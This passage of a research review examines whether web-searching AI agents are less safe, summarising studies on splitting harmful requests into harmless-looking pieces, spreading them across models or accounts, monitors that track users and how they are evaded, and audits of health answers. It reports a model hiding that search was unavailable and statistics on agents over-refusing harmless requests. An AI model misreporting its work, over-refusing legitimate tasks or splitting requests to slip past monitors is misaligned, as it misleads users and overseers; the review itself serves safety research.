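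In another test, the team removed the refusal pattern from the model's internal activity, and the share of responses judged compliant rose from 8% to 32%. This shows that the pattern influences refusals, but it doesn't show that a research role works by suppressing the pattern. The 8% starting figure is also puzzling, because the same model in the same agent complied 42% of the time in the main results.

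The most useful experiment added the parts of the agent one at a time. QwQ-32B's judged compliance was 7% alone, 16% with a role description, then 19% with web access, 23% with long examples, and 42% in the full multi-step agent. These figures are approximate, since the main results give 0% for the model alone. More than half of the increase came with the multi-step process. Removing web search from the full agent left compliance about the same but lowered the DeepREJECT average from 2.31 to 1.71. For this model, dividing the work seems to have weakened refusals, while the web pages seem mainly to have made the reports more informative.

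Web access affected QwQ-32B less here than the experiments with fetched pages would suggest for a Qwen model. One possible reason is that QwQ-32B could refuse before it searched, whereas Nawal and colleagues told their models to fetch a page, and the timing of that fetch affected refusals.

### The theory of harmless answers that add up

A person who divides a request deliberately does not need the model to produce anything forbidden. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call such a person an "inferential adversary", meaning someone who works out forbidden knowledge from permitted answers. Their measure of success is how much the answers improve the person's knowledge:

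L = p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the person's confidence in the correct answer to the forbidden question beforehand and afterwards. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives L ≈ 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold but gives only about 0.02, because the person's confidence is still very low.

The team tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. They used small models to query a larger one protected by the same filter. Asking milder, related questions leaked more information on average than trying to force a direct answer in all four comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in three. The milder questions also triggered the filter less often. These results show that hazardous knowledge leaks, but they don't measure the resulting danger, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than carrying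 out a harmful project.

The theory also gives a limit on the total. If no single answer can leak more than ε, then k answers can leak at most kε, plus an extra term if the answers depend on one another. A provider that wants a guarantee therefore has to make ε very small. One method is to return the real answer only with probability

t = ε / (the largest possible leak from one answer)

and otherwise return nothing. Suppose one answer could leak up to 0.5, and the provider wants ten independent answers together to leak no more than that. Then ε is 0.05 and t is 0.1, so the system answers only one question in ten. Honest users lose nine-tenths of the value of the service on every question to which the rule applies.

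Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general version of this trade-off. It is mildest when the knowledge that honest users want differs from the forbidden knowledge. They compare the problem to data privacy, where removing names from a dataset did not protect people because combinations of other details could still identify them. Their guarantee requires the provider to specify the forbidden answers and what an adversary might already know, which would be difficult on the open web. The proof is better read as showing that some trade-off is unavoidable than as a design for a safeguard.

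### When a person divides the request

A person can also divide the work between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied tasks with a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. A strong model that refuses harmful requests can do the difficult part, and a weaker model that refuses less reliably can do the harmful part.

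On 300 tasks that asked for program code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Alone, Claude never succeeded and Llama succeeded 2% of the time. To test whether splitting the tasks was enough, Jones and colleagues also had Llama do both parts. It succeeded only 3.3% of the time, so the higher success rate depended on Claude doing the harmless part.

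The gain depended on which weaker model was used. Llama 2 13B succeeded only 4% of the time with the same help, and Mixtral, which succeeded a quarter of the time on its own, gained at most 6 points. GPT-4 judged all the results, and none of the models searched the web. A deep research agent could plausibly take the strong model's role, because finding and organising technical material is often difficult and harmless in itself. Testing the agent's refusals would then not reveal its contribution.

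Recent models are still vulnerable when a harmful project is split into steps that all go to the same model. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as agents that could search the web. They presented two harmful projects in three ways. The average success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a new agent with no memory of the others. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the steps were separate, so better task performance doesn't fully explain the higher success rates.

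Splitting the request made no meaningful difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, despite the increase in other models. A run counted as successful if it obtained at least half of a project's components, all weighted equally, so a successful run may not have produced anything that worked.

Liao and colleagues split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and put the questions to eight models. About 90% of the replies contained no refusal, 7% contained a partial refusal and 3% were outright refusals. GPT-5.2 gave partial refusals most often, 19% of the time, but these still left enough information to assemble, and AI judges rated its combined answers among the more useful ones for the harmful goals.

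Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families also tended to give more useful pieces than smaller ones. The paper offers a mathematical reason, with a limit on how far a model's risk can differ from the risk already present in its training data:

|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

R is the chance that k answers from the model combine into something forbidden. R* is the same chance if the answers exactly followed the patterns of the training data, and Δ measures how imperfectly the model has learned those patterns. With five questions and Δ = 0.02, R and R* can differ by up to 0.22. With Δ = 0.002, they can differ by at most 0.07. Better learning brings R closer to R*. This raises the risk only if the data contained the material for the harmful result and the smaller model had failed to reproduce it.

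### Checking a whole research task

When an agent divides a request itself, the developer can see every step. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepResearchGuard, which checks the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the final report. It stops the task if it finds a severe problem and edits the material if it finds a milder one.

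Researchers tested DeepResearchGuard on 828 requests, using research agents based on five models. It raised the share of unsafe requests that the agents stopped by an average of 16.5 percentage points, to between 54% and 61%, so about four in ten still got through. The test set also includes malformed and oversized requests, so these figures probably do not measure protection from dangerous requests alone.

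With the guard, the agents refused 6% to 7% of harmless requests. Without it, the agents built on four of the models had refused 13% to 16%. Their rates fell perhaps because the guard edits doubtful requests that the agent would otherwise have declined. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 4% to 6%.

Most of the benefit came from checking the initial request. With o4-mini, that check alone raised the success rate from 32% to 45%, and checks on the plan, the sources and the report together added another 9 points. The later checks were unreliable. Depending on the model, the plan check wrongly flagged between 16% and 58% of acceptable plans, and the source check detected harmful sources in only 12% to 35% of cases.

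Chen and colleagues instead used their harmfulness probe to monitor the agent's internal activity at each stage, and ended the task after repeated warnings. The share of StrongREJECT replies without a refusal phrase fell from 49% to 5%, and the share judged compliant fell from 42% to 5%. They acknowledge that such an aggressive rule may also stop harmless research, but they did not measure how often it does, so the result cannot be compared fairly with DeepResearchGuard's.

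Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors that read an agent's conversation as it carries out a series of requests, typically seven. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on no more than 10% of harmless conversations. Gemma 4 caught 78% of the harmful tasks when it read only the agent's current message, and up to 96% when it read the whole conversation so far. Judging steps separately still caught most harmful tasks because the agent's own actions often became openly harmful at some point.

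A false-alarm rate of 10% would be a serious problem in ordinary use. If 100 out of 100,000 research tasks were harmful, such a monitor would catch between 78 and 96 of them but also flag almost 10,000 legitimate tasks.

The monitors also tended to react too soon. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as well timed if it came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the completion of the harmful goal. Most of the Gemma monitors gave well-timed warnings in only 14% to 50% of harmful tasks. Nearly all the badly timed warnings were early, often at preparatory steps that caused no direct harm and that an honest researcher might also take. Even when the agent refused as soon as the request became harmful, most of the monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations. A single model wrote all the conversations, so the rates may differ in real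 ones.

### Checking across conversations and accounts

When a person spreads questions over several conversations, no single conversation contains the whole task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes "stateful defenses", which store a user's past questions and answers and block the user if that history suggests misuse.

Isak and Dressman tested this approach with their system, Magnet, which records which components of a known harmful project each user has obtained. Magnet caught 75% of harmful users, compared with 44.6% when each conversation was checked alone. About 95% of Magnet's warnings were correct, almost the same as for the separate checks, but the test set was balanced, and the proportion would be much lower where misuse is rare. Experts must also list the components of each project in advance, so Magnet can't recognise a project that nobody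 has listed.

*FragBench* (Mehta, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast on material from 24 real cyber campaigns. A judge that saw one prompt at a time did little better than chance, while detectors that followed each user scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on F1, a measure of both missed cases and false alarms where 1 is the best score. But the researchers had rewritten the prompts to get past the single-prompt judge, so the test was designed for that judge to fail.

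A system can also search past questions for ones that seem to serve the same purpose. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to do this. When they gave a safety classifier five related questions instead of one, the share of harmful goals it recognised rose from 52% to 74%. Among 50,000 ordinary user questions, the search's top result came from the same project 96% of the time, but this fell to 77% when the collection included similar questions from other projects. A wrong match could group a legitimate user's question with unrelated ones and make the combination look harmful. The provider would also have to keep and search sensitive histories.

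Someone can evade a system that tracks individual users by spreading the steps across several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to an AI judge. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of harmful campaigns and blocked 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% of the campaigns and blocked 2.7% of harmless conversations.

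The new monitor has a modest advantage over the standard one, and detection became harder as harmless traffic grew. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of campaigns at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for the standard monitor. In a test with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a 1.5% false-alarm rate means blocking about 400 harmless conversations. The tests involved software security tasks, so the rates could differ for research on other subjects.

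A monitor can respond to suspicion without blocking the user. TrajSafe, a system described in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), can continue normally, ask about the user's purpose, limit the answer, steer the conversation elsewhere or refuse. The paper reports few unnecessary refusals. With this range of responses, a false alarm would disrupt an honest researcher less, because they could explain the project and continue, although a dishonest user could also invent an explanation.

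## What have companies reported about their own research and browsing products?

OpenAI's tests mostly show that its research and browsing products give safe answers about as often as its other models, and that later products do better than earlier ones. These results reveal little about the effect of search, because nearly all of them compare different models. When OpenAI tested the same model with and without browsing, it measured the model's ability in subjects such as biology and hacking, not how readily the model answered harmful requests.

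### OpenAI's first research agent

OpenAI's February 2025 safety document for deep research includes a case that illustrates the risk that the agent would give more detail than other models. An outside tester used deep research to find the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting and facilitating violence.

OpenAI trained the agent further to refuse prohibited requests, and added filters, a blocklist and monitoring for abuse. It then measured how often the agent and some earlier models avoided unsafe answers. Several tests drew on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A score of 1 means no unsafe answers, and a dash means OpenAI gave no score.

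| Test | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o1 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests | 0.98 | – | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Harder requests | 0.80 | 0.91 | – | 0.89 |
| Prompts designed to get past refusals | 0.89 | – | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Hardest red-team conversations | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Requests for risky advice | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

Deep research scored below o1 on all four tests that included both, though by only 0.01 on risky advice. It scored above GPT-4o on every test except the standard one. o3-mini scored low on the red-team conversations because OpenAI had chosen conversations in which that model had failed. Deep research was the least likely of the three models tested to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.79 for o1 and 0.71 for GPT-4o.

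These results don't show the effect of search alone. Deep research ran on an early version of o3, a newer model than the others in the table, and OpenAI had trained it on browsing tasks and on safety examples written for browsing. If search made the model less safe and the extra training made it safer by the same amount, the scores would show no change. Safe-answer scores for deep research with browsing turned off would have helped separate the two effects, but OpenAI didn't report any.

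The risky-advice test began with red-teamers trying to get unsafe advice, such as help with planning an attack, from models that could all browse. They ranked the answers by safety, placing deep research above GPT-4o 59% of the time but o3-mini above deep research 55% of the time. OpenAI then turned the conversations into the automated test in the table, where deep research scored higher than o3-mini. The automated test therefore reversed the red-teamers' order for these two models, so small gaps between scores in the table don't mean much.

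### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI combined deep research with Operator, its tool for web tasks, into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) mainly compares the product's safety with that of o3, a model from the same family. On difficult conversations that resembled real use, ChatGPT agent gave safe answers more often than o3 in all 11 categories, including violent wrongdoing (93.3% versus 83.8%) and self-harm instructions (94.7% versus 89.4%). It also scored almost perfectly in every category of an older test, which OpenAI considered too easy to still be useful.

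ChatGPT agent and o3 are a closer match than deep research and o1, but they also differ in their training. OpenAI said that o3 could browse in the tests of factual accuracy, but did not say whether it could in the safety tests. If it could, neither system was tested for safety without web access. If it could not, ChatGPT agent was safer despite its web access, perhaps because of its additional safety training.

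OpenAI also blocked ChatGPT agent from visiting certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activity, but did not report how much this helped. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, removing unsafe documents from search results barely changed the rate of harmful answers, so blocking sites may do little without other measures.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" risk for biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling severe risks. A model qualifies for this rating if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but applied the rating as a precaution because a series of small improvements might together cross the threshold even if no single one clearly did. Five months earlier, OpenAI had rated deep research "Medium" and described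 its models as "on the cusp" of High.

### Assembling information about a person

A research agent can also harm someone who has never used it, by combining scattered facts about them into a profile that could help a stalker.

OpenAI had long trained its models not to give out a private person's home address, even if the address was online. For deep research, OpenAI updated its rules on personal data, wrote new training examples and added a blocklist. It then used 55 prompts written by people and 200 generated automatically to test whether the agent followed the rules.

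| Prompts | Without protections | With protections |
|---|---|---|
| 55 written by people | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 200 generated automatically | 0.78 | 0.98 |

If each prompt counted as a pass or a fail, the protections reduced the failures from about 17 to 2 in the first set and from 44 to 4 in the second. OpenAI called the unprotected version "rails free" without defining the term, so it is unclear which protections that version lacked. The comparison does not measure the effect of search, because both versions were research agents.

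Refusing the request is a more promising safeguard here than filtering pages, because a user who asks for everything about a named private individual has already revealed their aim. But the user could hide that aim by asking about the individual's workplace, home town and relatives in separate conversations. OpenAI did not report whether its prompts included requests split up this way. It also did not report separately how often the protections blocked legitimate searches, such as checking a landlord's record or tracing a lost relative.

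For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI prohibited online research to "fetch or infer" personal data that people would expect to be private. The word "infer" extends the ban to facts that appear on no single page. The agent correctly refused 98.5% of the privacy-invading tasks in a dedicated test. On the conversations that resembled real use, however, it gave safe answers about personal data 93.2% of the time, compared with 92.5% for o3, the smallest improvement in any of the 11 categories.

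### Does browsing improve answers about biology?

OpenAI tested deep research on biology questions with and without browsing, and these are matched comparisons. Browsing made little difference on most of the tests:

- On questions about correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, the released agent scored 28% with browsing and 27% without.
- On unpublished questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the scores were 72% and 68%.
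- On a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, they were 90% and 87%.

OpenAI later said the second test had 60 questions, so a gain of four percentage points amounts to two or three questions.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this. OpenAI designed the practical-knowledge test around unwritten facts that a person could learn only by doing the experiment or by knowing people in the field, so a search could not find them. The exception was a set of unpublished virology questions, where OpenAI said browsing helped because the agent found useful information online.

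SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that ChatGPT agent performed at about o3's level on tasks that gained little from combining sources, and better on tasks that depended on it. On 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent failed as well. SecureBio then chose ten questions that required a thorough search of the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5.

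That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because SecureBio picked questions that o3 typically answered incorrectly. Ten questions are also too few for a precise estimate. But the result fits the findings of two SecureBio virologists who questioned the agent for about ten hours. They reported that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models and led to information in obscure publications. They also found that it could handle a request with several parts, from background knowledge to practical help, in one interaction. SecureBio concluded that the ability to find and combine sources gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

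Seven other biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the agent. They thought that it could reduce days of research to minutes, and that graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience would benefit most. They also found errors that could delay a moderately experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

SecureBio and the seven experts used a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained not to refuse. Their findings therefore describe what the system could do, which may be far more than a customer could obtain. In tests of deep research, for example, a version without the final safety training scored above 20% on long questions about every stage of creating biological threats, even without browsing. The versions with safety training refused reliably and scored 0% on all the stages involving physical work.

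### Safeguards around the model

ChatGPT agent has several safeguards in addition to the model's own training. A fast classifier first checks whether the material concerns biology. If it does, a second model reasons about how dangerous it is and decides whether the user may see it. These monitors scan the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and its final answer. Scanning tool calls matters because a model can refuse a request in words while still fetching a page for it, as Nawal and colleagues found. OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards and bans users who seem to be trying to create a biological threat.

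OpenAI tested these layers separately. Without the monitors, the model responded safely 87.9% of the time to difficult prompts from red-teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. In other tests, the classifier detected 96.0% of biological material and the second model detected 83.8% of the dangerous material in a set of hard cases.

A rough calculation shows what the layers could achieve together. Out of 1,000 difficult prompts, the model would answer about 121 unsafely. If the monitors performed as they did in their own tests, the number of unsafe answers that reached the user would be

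121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) ≈ 24

The calculation gives 2.4% instead of 12.1%. It assumes that the layers fail independently, which is optimistic, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past a monitor. The tests also used different material. The protection also hinders legitimate users, since about 35% of what the second model flagged in the hard cases was acceptable.

FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested the system for 40 hours and found three ways to get past some, but not all, of its layers of protection. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven attacks that worked across many requests on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed them.

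OpenAI identified a remaining risk that is especially relevant to research agents. Dangerous information could appear briefly in the agent's progress display before a monitor blocked the final answer. OpenAI thought that such fragments would rarely be detailed enough to cause harm, but a test that scores only final answers would miss them.

The other risk is that a user could collect individually harmless pieces of information over several sessions. OpenAI considered this risk low because ChatGPT agent had given novices no large advantage in a quiz experiment. But each quiz lasted an hour, and OpenAI expected a real attempt to cause severe harm to take weeks or months. The quiz is therefore weak evidence about what a user could collect over that time, especially since models often answered the separate pieces in the experiments on split-up requests.

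### GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and Dots

OpenAI's 2026 documents mostly compare each new model with the previous one. OpenAI rated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family High for biology and chemistry, and for cybersecurity. When it updated two of them in August, it ran all the safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use. Long research tasks normally involve much more reasoning, so the scores may not apply to them.

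SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in its family, with OpenAI's biological content filters off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored 68% on a test of rare specialist knowledge, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested the model's safeguards after its limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. SecureBio does not specify in its summary whether the model could search the web in these tests, so the 66% figure may not hold for a research task.

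GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was safer on most measures. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for the model's own responses to biology requests, without the monitors. It also includes results from SecureBio, which tested a version with safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to severe requests (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 99.8% |
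| Safe responses to dual-use requests (OpenAI) | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| High-risk requests refused (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests allowed (SecureBio) | 99% | 95.3% |

On SecureBio's test, Astra let through about half as many high-risk requests as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones.

OpenAI also tested Astra on harmful tasks that involved tools, and judged its actions as well as its final reply. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that Astra handled requests for help with violent attacks or fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests are closer to a research agent's work than ordinary chat tests are, but they compare two models rather than one model with and without tools.

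OpenAI also gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tasks that would normally require a search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, 77.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's final answers did not mention that search was unavailable, compared with 1.6% of Astra's. Someone measuring the effect of search who relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's answers could easily mistake an answer written without search for a researched one.

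At the end of September, OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that run on Astra. Each Dot has its own browser and cloud computer and can work for long periods without prompting. OpenAI focused its additional tests on whether malicious emails or web pages could hijack a Dot and whether a Dot would exceed its user's instructions. OpenAI also checked whether its misuse safeguards worked as well in Dots as in Codex, its coding product. The safeguards blocked 87.5% of high-risk cybersecurity activity in Dots and 85% in Codex. This check covered only cybersecurity, and for biology OpenAI referred readers to its Astra results.

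The most recent outside testing shows that whether a model refuses dangerous requests can depend heavily on the safeguards around it. In October 2026 SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released the following month. One test measured whether the model would help someone evade the safety checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the biological classifiers rarely refused, while versions with the full production safeguards always did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

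### Why academic results look worse

Academic researchers have mostly found that search makes a model less safe, while OpenAI's browsing products score about as well as its other models on safety tests, or better. These findings can both be correct because the tests differ. Academics usually add search to a finished model and change nothing else, whereas OpenAI adds search, retrains the model and adds monitors before measuring the result. The academic experiments are therefore better evidence about the effect of search itself, and OpenAI's tests tell us more about the products its customers receive.

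Production safeguards explain part of the difference. Most of the academic experiments used open models, which had no outside monitors, and in GPT-6.2 Astra, monitors made refusals consistent where they had been rare. But the monitors OpenAI describes for ChatGPT agent and Astra cover only a few subjects, mainly biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Blocking a harmful question about economics or law would depend on the model's training and more general filters. In SciHazard, which includes both subjects, o3 Deep Research answered more than half of the hazardous questions.

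Stronger models also tend to lose less of their safety when they gain access to outside text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the larger Gemma models followed this pattern. Model strength doesn't fully explain the differences either, because o3 refused far less often in its research version.

The choice of test matters at least as much. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of severe biology requests in OpenAI's test but refused 66% of high-risk ones in SecureBio's. The two tests used different prompts and measures. OpenAI counted safe responses, which can include harmless general answers. SecureBio counted refusals, including replies that did not really answer the question, and has noted that the other responses vary in risk.

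OpenAI also built the difficult conversations for its general safety tests around cases that its existing models had handled badly, which favours new models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. If a test contains only the requests that the older model failed, the older model scores 0% and the newer one 90%, although neither is safer overall. The real effect is surely smaller, because OpenAI draws on several models and their failures overlap. Still, this selection may explain some of Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol on those conversations.

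### What remains unpublished

Companies do not always publish safety documents when they release a product. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI published its safety document for deep research weeks after launch. It also reported that Google had not published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 April 2025, although Google had said a week earlier that one was coming. Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release.

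Companies may have run tests whose results they did not publish. OpenAI keeps a fuller report on its safeguards internal, partly because the details could help attackers. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers share many details of their tests with selected outside organisations, such as national AI safety institutes. This allows some independent checking but does not show other researchers whether search was on during the tests.

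Google's research agent and its underlying model also need separate evidence, because SciHazard's ratings of Google's agent and standard model differed. Google DeepMind used published literature, case studies and expert surveys to assess whether Gemini 3 Pro could help someone cause severe chemical or biological harm, and called its estimates of harm highly uncertain. In December 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) announced a more powerful research agent that developers could build into their own products.

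OpenAI's results are also no substitute for results from other companies. Anthropic's Claude, Perplexity, xAI's Grok and Meta's Muse agent use different models, safety training and filters. In the academic experiments, the differences between models were often larger than the effect of adding tools.

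## Do AI search products give dangerous health and self-harm advice?

Sometimes they do. A 2026 audit tested Google's AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions. For more than 2,000 of them, physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the answers to those questions contained one. In a separate test on children's accounts, AI Overviews failed to point to help in 42% of the cases that called for it. Neither test included the same model without search, so neither shows how much search contributed. There is very little evidence on how often such answers injure anyone.

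With health questions, the person at risk is usually the user, and harm can occur without anyone intending it. An AI search product can repeat a false claim from a web page, omit the context that makes a true claim safe to use, or misread a correct page. It can also give information that is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone in crisis, who should have received a helpline number instead. Better sources would help only with bad pages, because the other failures can occur even when the page is excellent.

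### The Guardian's investigation

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation of Google's AI Overviews on health topics. Its reporters ran searches and sent the resulting summaries to charities and medical experts. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*, Pancreatic Cancer UK called one summary's advice that patients avoid high-fat foods "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave them too unwell for treatment. The Eve Appeal, another cancer charity, found a summary that wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Mind, a mental health charity, said that some summaries about psychosis and eating disorders could lead people to avoid seeking help.

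The summaries about liver blood tests gave standard ranges, which may have been copied correctly from a reliable page, but did not mention that these vary with age, sex and ethnicity. According to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026), someone with serious liver disease could compare their results with those ranges and wrongly conclude that they were healthy.

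Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that as far as it could tell, the summaries linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It also said that the vast majority of AI Overviews were factual, and that they were as accurate as featured snippets, the passages that Google copies from a single web page and shows near the top of the results.

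Google then removed AI Overviews for the liver searches the Guardian had named, but the Guardian found that slightly reworded versions still produced them. According to the news site Storyboard18, none of the reworded searches showed an overview several hours after the Guardian reported this, although Google still offered to answer the question in AI Mode, its conversational search feature. Google later dropped another health feature, "What People Suggest", but told the Guardian that the decision was unrelated to quality or safety, Search Engine Journal reports.

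Mind responded with a year-long inquiry into AI and mental health. The Patient Information Forum (PIF), a British membership organisation that supported the Guardian's investigation, describes a small test by Mind's staff in *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health*. The staff gave themselves 20 minutes to search as people with mental health problems might, and found serious errors within two minutes. They read in one overview that starvation was healthy, and in another that a staff member's imagined stalker was real.

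These examples show that specialists could easily find serious errors. The examples don't show how often such errors occur, because people looking for bad answers record only the bad ones. Estimating a rate requires a large set of questions chosen in advance.

### How often the answers are wrong

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had listed what a good answer to each question should include and, often, what it should avoid. Google showed an AI Overview for 96.4% of the questions.

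The AI model GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against the physicians' lists. On a sample of answers that physicians also graded, its grades matched theirs slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched one another.

| Measure | Overviews graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Made a false or potentially harmful claim that physicians had named | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
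| Directed the user to care with appropriate urgency in an emergency question | 413 | 94.9% |
| Share of available points for accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
| Share of available points for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |

The overviews look much safer under the general check than under the specific one, but 28% of those that passed the general check still made a claim that physicians had specifically warned against.

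The 22.2% error rate covers only the questions for which physicians had named a specific error to look for. It amounts to about 458 overviews, or 13% of the 3,474 that the team could use. Overviews for the other questions may also contain errors, but the rate may be lower because physicians probably named claims that they thought a model was likely to make.

Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost points and errors for only 11%, so the accuracy score does not mean that almost half of the content was false. Some omissions reflect the format, since the overviews averaged 283 words and HealthBench's lists were designed for somewhat longer chatbot answers. But an omission can be as dangerous as an error, as the liver ranges show.

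HealthBench questions are longer than typical searches. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,714 shorter questions, their main conclusions did not change.

### Where the errors come from

Poor sources seem to explain only a small part of the problem. The AI Overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary results, and relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline and less on government and academic sites. The pages they cited scored lower on four of six credibility measures, but the differences were small. The quality of the cited pages was almost unrelated to the accuracy and completeness of the answer.

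The larger gap was between the answers and the pages they cited. Agnoli and colleagues used a classifier, a model trained to check statements against source documents, and corrected its results for known mistakes. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements the classifier could check (plus or minus about 12 percentage points). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor about a child who had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

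Xu and colleagues found a much lower rate of unsupported claims, 11%, in an earlier audit of AI Overviews on non-medical subjects. They used simpler questions and a different method, so the gap does not necessarily mean Google handles medical pages worse.

A statement that the cited page does not support may still be true, and the model may have learned it in training rather than misread the page. The results make this plausible, because better-supported overviews were no more accurate, and overviews without citations earned about as many points for accuracy and completeness (40.4%) as those with citations (39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely mostly on memory, or may write an answer and then look for pages to cite. They could not test these explanations without a closed-book version of the same system. In the earlier experiments with opposing pages, harmful detail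 also seemed to come largely from the model's memory.

False claims reach AI systems from published material. The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) describes an invented disease that several chatbots treated as real, even though the material about it mentioned a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, the starship from *Star Trek*. The disease also appeared in the scientific literature. A model could pick up such a claim in training or through search, and through search it could repeat the claim within days of its publication.

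Even with search, AI products can give out-of-date practical details. When the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested two of Google's AI features in 2026, both sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had closed in 2023.

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025 and compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet when both appeared. Both appeared for 322 searches, and human coders found that they conflicted in about a third of these cases, so a parent's answer could depend on which one they read. Outright contradictions, such as "safe" and "unsafe", made up only 1.8% of the pairs, and differences in numbers made up 18.7%. The other conflicts mostly involved different conditions or levels of risk. A conflict does not show which answer is wrong, so this is not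 an error rate for AI Overviews.

The same study found some signs that Google filters its overviews effectively. The code of the results pages contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden overviews also disagreed with the snippets far more often than the visible ones did. Hu and colleagues found no evidence that the overviews tended to confirm the assumption in a question. Asking whether something was "unsafe" instead of "safe" did not reliably produce a more negative answer.

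### Answers to people in crisis

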